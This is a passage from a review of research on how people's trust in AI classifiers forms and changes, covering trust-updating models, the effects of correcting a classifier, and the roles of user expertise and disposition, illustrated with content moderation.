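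In the model, failures can also move trust more than successes even if the user weighs them equally. If both have a weight of 1, a failure lowers the moderator's trust from 0.80 to 0.73, while a success raises it only to 0.82. Someone who expects the classifier to be right 80% of the time learns more from an error because it is more surprising. The larger effect of failures in the experiment by Yang and colleagues therefore doesn't prove bias, since their aid was right at least 70% of the time. Showing that people give failures extra weight requires estimating the weights. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, which describes a deepfake-detection experiment, also models trust as a response to what the user expected.

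If a classifier's accuracy r stays the same, trust in the model eventually settles at

r × (weight of a success) / [r × (weight of a success) + (1 − r) × (weight of a failure)]

If successes and failures count equally, trust settles at the classifier's accuracy, r. If failures count three times as much as successes, trust settles at 0.75 for a classifier that is 90% accurate and at 0.57 for one that is 80% accurate. Trust below the classifier's accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the user is too distrustful, because a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy and an error may do more harm than a correct verdict does good.

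Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while watching for threats, which the drones also tried to detect. The drones' detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model based on Lee and Moray's work and 0.139 for another existing model.

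Some of that accuracy came from the person's own ratings. When the model received a new rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. Guo and Yang did not compare the model with simply repeating each person's last known rating, which would work well for anyone whose trust was stable.

The model also did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicted, "oscillators" changed theirs widely in both directions, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Guo and Yang also assumed that the system's ability stays constant and that users learn at once whether it succeeded. Neither assumption holds for a moderator whose classifier receives updates and whose decisions go to appeal weeks later.

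Another limitation is that the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust. A moderator who starts with s = 8 and f = 2 and then sees 13 successes and one failure ends with s = 21, f = 5 and trust of 0.81, whether the failure comes first or last. If late, severe errors leave people with less trust than early ones, as Freel and colleagues concluded, the model would also need to account for when errors occur.

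One solution is to let old experiences fade. If s and f both shrink by 10% before each new case, the same moderator ends with trust of 0.88 when the failure comes first and 0.71 when it comes last. But fading would make trust less stable in long-standing users, because their totals would never grow large enough to limit the effect of a new failure.

Other people's experiences may also affect a user's trust. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams of people and robots, so that a person's trust in a robot also changes when a teammate reports their own trust in it. It assumes that teammates report their trust honestly and as a single number.

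### When feedback changes nothing

In the Beta model, every success or failure changes trust at least a little, but people's own reports often don't change at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. After every trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. These estimates measure perceived accuracy, not trust itself.

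The researchers compared these estimates with a benchmark for rational updating, the Beta model with equal weights for successes and failures. On average, participants updated in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark.

They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. A final estimate ten points higher on one task predicted a starting estimate three to four points higher on the next. If a platform uses one system to detect both spam and harassment, mistakes about spam might therefore reduce moderators' confidence in the harassment flags.

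*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), by the same team, reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback. Among the estimates that changed, people moved about 95% as far as the benchmark, compared with 49% across all classifiable sequences. Average trust might therefore decline smoothly because, at any given moment, a few people change their minds sharply while most don't change theirs at all.

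However, the 95% figure does not measure how well people learn, because it includes only the estimates that changed, which makes people look more responsive than they are. A person who left an estimate unchanged could also have changed their belief slightly and not bothered to report it. People were more likely to change their estimates when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

Biswas and colleagues then compared 18 models to try to identify the rule that each participant followed on each task. The model in which the estimate never changed fitted best for 233 of 656 sequences. The next most common best fit was a model that gives successes and failures different weights, as Guo and Yang's does. But when the researchers simulated people who followed a known rule, their method correctly identified the no-change rule only 60% of the time and the unequal-weights rule 40% of the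 time, so ten cases are too few to tell how a particular person updates their estimate.

### Hidden states of trust

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, modelled trust as a small number of states instead of a continuous score. Their hidden Markov model assumes that a user is always in one state, which researchers cannot observe and must infer from the user's decisions. It has three parts:

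1. The user's background and the first case determine the probability of starting in each state.
2. After each case, the user may stay in the same state or move to another. The probabilities depend on the current state, the next case, the stakes and what happened on the last case.
3. The state, together with the case and the latest feedback, determines the probability that the user accepts the classifier's output.

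For example, a moderator in a high-trust state might accept 95% of flags and have a 10% chance of dropping to medium trust after each wrong flag. Because the model is probabilistic, it can represent a moderator who keeps trusting the classifier after three errors but loses trust after the fourth.

To fit the model, Li and colleagues recruited 245 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether 20 individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each individual's profile with an AI's prediction, made a decision and immediately learned whether it was correct. The AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases. Participants gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong one, depending on their group.

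The model fitted the data best with three states, which the researchers named low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each one accepted the AI's predictions. It predicted held-out participants' decisions better than several alternatives, including one in which users weigh the expected gains and losses of following the AI. Removing feedback from either the changes between states or the decision to accept made its predictions noticeably worse. Feedback therefore seems to affect reliance both directly and by changing trust.

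People in the high state were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting a correct prediction than after accepting a wrong one. Heavier penalties made people 1.6 to 4.3 points more likely to remain in their current state. Li and colleagues interpret this as more stable trust when the stakes are high, but they give no margins of error for these small differences.

The states may not measure trust, despite their names. If they did, correct advice should have helped people out of the low state, but people there were 19 points more likely to stay after accepting a correct prediction than after accepting a wrong one. Participants never rated their trust, so the data can't show that the states correspond to an attitude. Participants also made no judgement of their own before seeing the AI's prediction, so those in the "high trust" state may just have agreed with the AI more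 often.

### Predicting trust across sessions

These experiments lasted one sitting, or a few days at most, and most gave feedback immediately. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, followed 53 people through five sessions with two days between them. Participants viewed 30 images in each session. For each image, they judged whether it contained a soldier, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 at the start and after every ten images.

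Participants received feedback the day after each session, as soldiers might when they debrief after a mission. All three groups saw how they ranked against other participants. One group also saw scores for themselves, the AI and their final decisions. A second also saw six past cases with the right answers and an explanation of the AI's output. The third saw only the ranking.

The researchers used ten predictors, including the participant's identity number, their first trust rating, the type of feedback, how often they had disagreed with the AI and how many more errors they had made than the AI had. They left out the first session's ratings, which varied widely. A decision tree performed best of the six kinds of model they tried. It divides the data through a series of questions, such as whether the first trust rating was above 4. The tree explained 65% of the variation in the ratings held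 back for testing, with a typical error of 0.72 points. Adding running totals, such as the number of disagreements since the start, raised the share of variation explained to about 70%.

Most of that success came from knowing who the person was and how much they had trusted the AI at the start. Removing the first trust rating lowered the share of variation explained by 18 percentage points, and removing the person's identity number lowered it by nine. Removing any other predictor changed it by about two points or less.

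An identity number can help only if the same person's ratings appear in both the training and test data. The 65% therefore measures how well the model fills in missing ratings for people it already has data on. The model would probably do worse for a new moderator.

### Prediction and cause

The first trust rating was the most useful predictor, but raising it would not necessarily make people trust the AI more weeks later. People who are generally trusting may give high ratings at both times, and a persuasive launch presentation would not make a sceptical moderator generally trusting. A predictor that contributes little to the model may still affect trust. Disagreements with the AI, for example, might reduce trust a good deal, but removing them from the model would make little difference if other predictors contained much of the same information.

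A model can also predict well while misrepresenting what goes on in the user's mind. The Beta model treats trust as a quantity that changes with every case, while the hidden Markov model treats it as a state that may not change for many cases, yet both predict people's responses reasonably well.

Causal evidence is stronger where researchers used random assignment, as Freel and colleagues did for severe errors and Li and colleagues did for penalties. But Li and colleagues could not randomly assign who followed a wrong prediction, because participants made that choice themselves, and people who accept bad advice may differ from those who reject it.

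An experiment could combine the two approaches by placing errors at random points in a long series of cases and measuring trust and reliance after each one. That would show how far a severe error lowers trust and for how long, and researchers could compare the results with the Beta model's predictions. Until then, a platform could use a predictive model to spot moderators whose trust is falling, but it would need an experiment to learn what would restore that trust.

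## What correcting a classifier does to trust in it

Some moderators can correct a classifier's verdicts instead of just accepting or rejecting them, and the platform may use those corrections to retrain it. One could expect this to either raise or lower their trust in the classifier.

Correcting a classifier might increase users' trust in it by giving them a say in the system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) cite two psychological studies from the 1990s in which people trusted decisions more if they had given input, and less if the decision-makers ignored that input. But corrections might also reduce trust by making errors more memorable. A moderator may approve a correct flag in a second but spend half a minute fixing a wrong one, and so remember the classifier as worse than it was.

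### Redrawing boxes around faces

Honeycutt and colleagues tested this with 153 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. The system made errors on 18 of the 90, either missing a face or boxing something else. All participants said whether each result was right. About half also had to fix the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. They read that the system would learn from their corrections, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so.

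The researchers had scripted every result. For some participants, the system's accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the last. For others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%. The researchers expected corrections to raise trust when the system improved and to lower it otherwise.

Making corrections lowered trust overall, with no sign that the effect depended on how the system's accuracy changed. The trust score was people's average agreement with three statements from the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, such as "The system performs reliably". People who made corrections scored lower (F(1, 147) = 7.61, p < 0.01), which works out to a Cohen's d of about 0.45. They also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy (F(1, 147) = 6.99, p < 0.01). But each of the six groups had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit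 from seeing the system improve.

Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting the errors made them more memorable, though they add that people may have found the work a nuisance. A third possibility is that people took each new error as a sign that the system had not learned from their corrections, since only those who made corrections had been told that it was learning.

### Separating the work from the promise of learning

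Six years later, the same team separated these explanations in the first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). The 107 participants saw the same kind of face detection, with accuracy fixed at 80%. Some redrew boxes and others only marked results right or wrong. In each group, some people read that the system was learning from them and others did not.

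The results differed from those of 2020 on all three of the main measures:

| Effect of redrawing boxes | 2020 study (153 people) | First 2026 experiment (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Estimated accuracy | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference (F(1, 103) = 3.71) |
| Perceived change in the system | No significant difference | More negative (F(1, 103) = 3.95, p < 0.05) |

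The one significant result in 2026, for how people think the system is changing, is hardly stronger than the result for estimated accuracy. Their F values correspond to p-values of about 0.0496 and 0.057, although the published p-value for the second is 0.050. This difference is too small to conclude that corrections affect how people think a system is changing but not how accurate they think it is.

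Telling people that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people felt ignored, because they may not have believed what they were told. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, they gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 7, just above neutral.

The 2026 experiment is also not an independent replication. It reuses 2020 data for two of its four groups, the people who redrew boxes for a "learning" system and those who only marked results for a system that was not said to learn. The researchers collected new data only for the other two groups. The lack of a difference in trust does not refute the earlier finding either, because if the true effect were as large as in 2020, a new experiment with 107 people would detect it only about two times in three.

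In the abstract of the 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues go beyond these results, writing that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved in response to their feedback". Only the 2020 data can support that claim, because accuracy never changed in the 2026 experiments. In the introduction, they also describe trust and perceived accuracy as lower among people who redrew boxes in the first experiment, but neither difference was significant.

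### Correcting the words behind a verdict

The second and third experiments used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It listed the five words that had contributed most to each classification, and it was right on 80% of the 45 passages. The researchers deliberately gave it some flaws, such as treating "hardware" as evidence that a passage was about history.

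One group gave the system no feedback. A second corrected its verdicts and rated how relevant its five words were. A third also revised the list of words. The second and third groups read that the system was learning from their feedback, which was again untrue.

The second experiment recruited 144 people from Mechanical Turk and the third 94 computing students. In both, the type of feedback had no significant effect on estimated accuracy or trust:

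| | Estimated accuracy | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | F(2, 137) = 0.95, p = 0.39 | F(2, 141) = 0.85, p = 0.43 |
| Third experiment | F(2, 91) = 0.87, p = 0.42 | F(2, 101) = 1.51, p = 0.23 |

The second experiment had about 48 people per group and the third had 31, so either could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in 2020. The degrees of freedom in the last trust test imply 104 participants, so it seems to include ten people whom the researchers had excluded for inaccurate answers.

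People's estimates of the classifier's accuracy changed over time even though its accuracy did not. They fell between the first and last rounds of the face-detection experiment but rose in the second and third experiments, which used text. The second experiment showed everyone the passages in the same order, so the later passages may just have made the classifier look better. In the third, which varied the order, the rise was about a quarter as large (generalised eta squared, an effect size, was 0.045 rather than 0.166). Estimates also rose among people who gave no feedback, so giving feedback cannot have caused the rise.

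### Mistakes and preferences

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast between faces and text to how subjective the corrections were. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so redrawing it means fixing a faulty system's mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, so revising the list is more like teaching the system their own judgment. The researchers suggest that this is also why earlier studies found benefits from giving users control.

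The best known of those studies does not fit this explanation well. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 students on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20.

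In a second study, with 816 people, even very little control made people more likely to choose the model. Forty-seven percent of those who could not change its forecasts chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by 10 or by 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust them by only 2.

These forecasts had right answers, as the photographs did, but participants adjusting them couldn't see those answers. Someone who deletes a box from a picture of a tree knows the system was wrong, but someone who raises a student's forecast from 60 to 65 may believe they are improving a good estimate. How obvious the errors are could therefore matter more than whether the correction is a matter of opinion.

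Dietvorst and colleagues also used a different measure, reliance, which is whether participants chose to use the model. In the first two studies, participants made that choice before adjusting anything, so the offer of control could attract people to a system even if the work of correcting it later put them off.

Their third study, with 818 people, tested what happened after people had used a model. Some participants made ten forecasts with a model they could adjust, while others had to accept its forecasts. Everyone then learned how large the errors had been. Those who had been able to adjust the model had more confidence in it relative to themselves, and 30% of them chose to use it unchanged for the next round, compared with 12% of the others. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that another difference between the groups may have contributed, because the people who had to accept the model's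 forecasts made none of their own and so had not seen how badly they might have done without it.

### Later tests of control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) replicated the effect of control on people's choices, using forecasts of bicycle rentals. In the preregistered study of 280 people, 51% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 74% chose it when they could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles (p = 0.003).

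The effect was smaller in *Putting a human in the loop*, where Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people choose between advice from an algorithm and equally accurate advice from another person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice and 73% when they could adjust it. A smaller effect would be expected because participants could adjust the human advice too. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues had found that letting people adjust forecasts increased the appeal of another person's forecasts about as much as that of an algorithm's.

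Letting people adjust a model's recommendations can also make decisions worse. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, adjustments reduced accuracy, and people were less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors. In the other two studies, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts on average, largely because fewer of them rejected it in favour of their own judgement.

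All three studies used numerical forecasts, which people can adjust by small amounts. A moderator can only keep or overrule a label such as "harassment", so the closest comparison is the group that could overrule half of the model's forecasts. *When AI moderates online content* (2022) reports an experiment closer to the moderator's job, in which 676 people saw a system classify posts for hate speech and suicidal thoughts. Letting people give the system feedback raised their trust in it, apparently by increasing their sense of agency.

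Helping to train a classifier before using it may affect trust differently from correcting it. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) had some of their 430 participants label three photographs of faces for a system that supposedly recognised emotions. Trust depended on how accurate the training labels looked, whether or not participants had done any labelling. The paper does not report whether labelling by itself raised trust.

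### When corrections to a text classifier raised trust

Results from another text classifier conflict more directly with the explanation based on subjectivity. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, each with 180 people who checked whether a model had correctly labeled 20 emails as hockey or baseball. Some gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed the model's labels, and some told it which three words it should use.

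The first model was about 75% accurate, and people who could give it feedback trusted it more and found it less frustrating. Among those who saw no explanations, about a quarter of the people who gave feedback expected the model to frustrate them, compared with half of those who couldn't. Yet whether an email is about hockey is as objective as whether a box contains a face. The second model was about 95% accurate, and asking people to suggest words, which Honeycutt and colleagues consider subjective feedback, reduced trust when people saw no explanation.

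The timing of the promised improvement may explain why feedback raised trust in the weaker model. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would use their feedback only after they had finished all 20 emails, then asked whether they would trust it to sort their boss's emails. Participants may have been rating the improved model they expected. In the face-detection study, by contrast, people kept finding errors after the system had supposedly learned from their feedback. A 75% accurate model also has more room to improve than a 95% accurate one.

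### What a direct test would need

Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity within an experiment, and that the text classifier's output was closer to an explanation than the face detector's. The experiments also differed in how many errors people saw, 18 from the face detector and nine from the text classifier. People redrew boxes only where the face detector had failed, but they could revise the text classifier's list of words even when it had classified the text correctly. If corrections lower trust by drawing attention to errors, having people review correct outputs as well as wrong ones should weaken the effect, however subjective the corrections are.

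None of the 2026 paper's three experiments found a significant effect on the trust score, so there is also no difference in trust within that paper to explain.

Researchers could directly test whether correcting a classifier affects trust differently depending on the standard moderators use. They would show all moderators the same posts, verdicts and highlighted words. One group would correct the highlights to match a fixed list of banned terms, so that each correction had a right answer, and another would correct them to match their own view of what makes a post offensive. Each group would need a comparison group that judged the highlights by the same standard but did not change them. The researchers would also have to keep the number of corrections and the time they took roughly equal between the two correcting groups.

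If corrections lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations under one standard and not at all under the other, such an experiment would need about 620 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three experiments of 2026 had 345 people in total. Honeycutt and colleagues required everyone in the correcting groups to fix the errors, so a further comparison could make corrections optional, as they are in many real systems. Moderators who can ignore a trivial mistake may resent it less, but those who choose to report errors may already distrust the classifier.

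## Experience, expertise and disposition of the user

Two moderators can read the same accuracy figure, see the same errors and still trust a classifier to different degrees. People often put this down to experience, but the word covers three things. A moderator may have judged harassment for ten years, may have used many AI systems, or may have worked with this particular classifier for a long time. Having one kind of experience doesn't imply having the others, and each could raise or lower trust:

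- **Skill in the task** gives users less reason to defer to a classifier, but it also helps them recognise a good one, because their agreement with a classifier is a better guide to its accuracy.
- **Familiarity with AI in general** may make users comfortable with it, or teach them how it fails.
- **Time with one classifier** reveals its record, which may be better or worse than the user expected.

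Most studies of skill and familiarity use a system that is new to all participants, so they cannot compare people with different amounts of prior experience using that system.

### Skill in the task

Studies that measure both trust and reliance give mixed support to the claim, which researchers often make, that experts rely on AI too little and novices too much. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) draws this claim from earlier work.

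Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, asked 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to diagnose 30 patients from retinal scans. Fifteen of the optometrists had more experience in a specialist retina clinic and 15 had less. They also saw an AI's diagnosis for 20 of the patients. The researchers chose many cases in which the AI was wrong or unsure.

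The less experienced optometrists reported more trust in the AI (p = 0.038) and less confidence in their own diagnoses (p = 0.012). But the groups did not differ significantly in how often their diagnoses were right (p = 0.24) or in how often they agreed with the AI. The published p-value for agreement, 0.080, is probably a misprint, because the F value beside it (0.065) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.80. With 15 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or larger, so it may have missed a smaller effect of experience on reliance.

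*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified airport security screeners with 31 students and found that the two groups differed in behaviour but not in reported trust. The researchers later excluded one student for poor performance. Participants searched 265 X-ray images for guns and knives, and half of each group had an aid that could report whether a bag contained one. The aid was right 75% of the time. It never missed a weapon, but it sometimes flagged a harmless bag or marked the wrong object.

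Screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's flags and students with 58%. When the aid reported no weapon, screeners agreed 96% of the time and students 88%. Both differences were significant. On Jian's trust questionnaire, screeners averaged 4.27 and students 3.95, but this difference was not significant. The published t value for trust, 1.83, is too large for these averages and their spread, which imply about 0.8.

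The screeners' higher agreement doesn't mean that the aid influenced them more. They were better at finding weapons, and the aid flagged every weapon, so they would have agreed with it more often even if they had ignored it. The average detection scores of the people who worked without the aid give a rough idea of how much more:

| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid: rejected bags containing a weapon | 76% | 48% |
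| With the aid: rejected bags that it flagged | 76% | 58% |
| Without the aid: passed harmless bags | 94% | 89% |
| With the aid: passed bags that it cleared | 96% | 88% |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable, because some flagged bags were harmless. Still, the groups differed about as much without the aid as with it, so skill alone could explain why screeners agreed with it more. The aid improved detection among students (d = 1.13) but not detectably among screeners (d = 0.14), although the difference between these effects narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The agreement figures also exclude three screeners who never switched the aid on and so relied on it least.

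Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts (screeners) used the aid to confirm their decisions while novices (students) used it as a guide, but they did not ask participants how they had used it. Students who trusted the aid more also agreed with more of its flags (a correlation of 0.56), while trust and agreement were almost uncorrelated among screeners (−0.06). With 15 students and 12 screeners, the difference between those correlations could easily be due to chance.

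*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience. They rated 24 photographs of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw an AI's rating and could then revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate.

The participants rarely changed their minds. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they moved to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they moved to a wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). The second rate is higher partly because the researchers counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a small shift could make a right answer wrong.

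More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and gave its ratings less weight. Their lower trust was associated with being misled less often, but also with accepting fewer good corrections. These effects were small. The lower trust associated with 20 more years of experience reduced the weight of advice by only about 0.02, although experience also had some effect independent of trust.

In this study, dermatologists with more years of experience were more confident, but experience was not significantly correlated with accuracy, either before or after they saw the AI's rating. The experienced dermatologists' scepticism may therefore have come from confidence in their own ability rather than from greater skill.

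How expert people consider themselves can also affect trust and reliance in opposite ways. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment on investment advice with 240 people. The 88 who called themselves advanced or expert investors moved less towards the AI's advice than the other 152, but rated the AI higher on moral trust (d = 0.41), which concerns a system's character more than its competence.

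Ohmoto, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated With Professionals' Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening for Autism*, surveyed 55 professionals in Japan who assess children for autism, including psychologists, therapists and nurses. Each watched two videos of a child drawing a triangle, saw whether an AI had classified the child as low or high risk, and rated their trust in that decision from 1 to 7. In a mixed-effects model of the 110 ratings, trust was 0.046 points lower for each extra year of professional experience (p = 0.03) and 0.17 points lower for each extra year of education that the profession required (p = 0.01).

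Among people of the same age, 20 more years of experience went with an estimated 0.9 points less trust. Each year of age went with 0.024 points more trust, though this was not significant. Someone both 20 years older and 20 years more experienced would therefore report only about 0.4 points less trust. The survey did not measure reliance, and the researchers had chosen two ambiguous cases, on which professionals agreed with the AI only 52% of the time.

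Autism professionals who were more confident in their own assessment of a child also trusted the AI's decision more (0.30 points per point of confidence, p < 0.001), although this may be because some of them tended to give high ratings on every scale. Among the dermatologists, confidence and trust were negatively correlated.

Experienced users seem somewhat less likely to be misled when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine readers of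 brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

Experience is a poorer predictor of who benefits from AI overall. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, neither years of experience nor specialising in chest imaging reliably predicted how AI assistance affected a radiologist's performance. Someone who resists wrong advice may also resist correct advice, as the dermatologists did, and the benefit and harm can cancel out.

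### Why experience may not be the cause

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to 20 years of practice, so these studies compare existing groups that may have differed in other ways. The airport screeners were 46 years old on average and the students 26, and 14 of the 30 screeners were women, compared with 24 of the 31 students. The screeners had also passed a selection process. If they had trusted the aid less than the students did, their age, sex or temperament could have been the reason.

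Selection can also happen over time, if self-reliant moderators tend to stay in the job while those who dislike deciding alone leave. Veterans would then trust the classifier less than newcomers do, even if no individual's trust had changed. Veterans also trained when AI was worse or absent, so their scepticism may come from when they trained, and today's newcomers may not share it when they reach the same seniority.

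Ohmoto and colleagues included age in their regression, but this only partly separates the effect of experience from that of age. Age and years of experience rise together, so the model has few people of the same age with very different amounts of experience to compare, and it can't adjust for anything the survey left out. The amount of education was also tied to profession, so its effect could reflect a difference between professions, such as physicians and nursery teachers.

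Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers, but a platform could randomly choose half of its new moderators to practise for a month without the classifier, then introduce it to everyone and compare the two groups' trust. This would isolate the effect of a month's extra skill, but not the effect of the confidence and habits that people acquire over decades.

### Familiarity with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to overrate it, and people with a lot to use it appropriately. To test this, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and let them change their answer. They randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

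The results partly fit. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% with more background and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. However, the published coefficients give 16% only for a background score of about 1, and nobody scored above 0.9, where the same model gives about 19%. People with a moderate background may therefore be the most easily swayed, but the best informed could be about as easily swayed as those who know almost nothing. These rates include both changes that improved the answer and changes that made it worse.

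Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI but reported almost the same trust in it (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). They changed their answers much less often (the paper gives two sets of rates, 14% against 23% and 6.5% against 11.6%).

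The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they had read that it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they had read that it was still in testing. Among the public, the rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Something other than knowledge of AI may explain this difference. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, and most were men, whereas most of the public sample were women. The cadets also took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cadets' training made the difference.

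In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people predicted whether students would drop out, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The table shows how often they switched when they disagreed with the AI:

| | Experience with AI | No experience with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participant right, AI wrong | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| Participant wrong, AI right | 47.1% | 51.0% |

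People with experience of AI were misled less often than people without it, but they also accepted fewer good corrections. The researchers did not test either difference, so both could be due to chance. People with experience followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 15 percentage points, compared with 11 for people without it, which is at most a weak sign that experience made them more selective.

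The researchers fitted a mixed-effects model to all the disagreements, without separating right advice from wrong. Experience with AI made no significant difference to switching among people who saw no explanation (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.50). It had a significant effect only in combination with written explanations, which multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 for people without experience and by about 1.8 for people with it. This was one of several combinations in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

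Studies of professionals also found little evidence that familiarity with technology matters much. The autism professionals' trust did not vary significantly with how often they used AI (p = 0.29). Among the dermatologists, neither enjoying technology nor feeling in control of it predicted trust or reliance. In an earlier study, Küper and a co-author had found that such attitudes did matter when laypeople classified paintings by period. Küper and colleagues suggest that dermatologists judge the AI's advice by what they know about skin, whereas people who know little about art have less knowledge to draw on.

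### Propensity to trust and personality

Some people trust more readily than others, even before they know anything about a particular system. Psychologists call this propensity to trust, and Wong and colleagues note that the 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman includes it as an influence on trust. Küper and colleagues measured it with six statements about technology in general, such as "Technology is reliable". Dermatologists who agreed more with them trusted the AI more and, through that trust, relied on it more.

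Dermatologists with a higher propensity to trust were more open to both good and bad advice from the AI. Each extra point of propensity on a five-point scale was associated with accepting about 2.5 percentage points more of the AI's good corrections, but also with keeping about three percentage points fewer right answers when the AI was wrong. Trust predicted reliance only modestly. It explained a reported 24% of the variation in how often dermatologists accepted good corrections, but the published test (F = 13.9) implies about 6%.

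General trust in information from AI also predicted the autism professionals' trust in the screening system. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.30 points more trust in the system (p = 0.008). But they answered the general question after watching the videos, so their opinion of this AI may have influenced their answer. All the measured characteristics together accounted for 33% of the variation in trust. Adding other stable differences between people, and differences between the two videos, brought the total to 84%, so much of what made some professionals more trusting than others remained unidentified.

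A favourable attitude to AI may also make people less vigilant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. Those who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct its mistakes. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about these people may have made them less careful.

There is less evidence on personality. Küper and colleagues expected dermatologists who enjoy demanding thought (those with a high "need for cognition") to trust and use the AI more, as a 2022 study by Waggoner and Kennedy had suggested. They found no effect, perhaps because the AI gave only a rating, with no reasoning to think about. A 2023 meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues found that users' characteristics had small effects on trust in AI overall.

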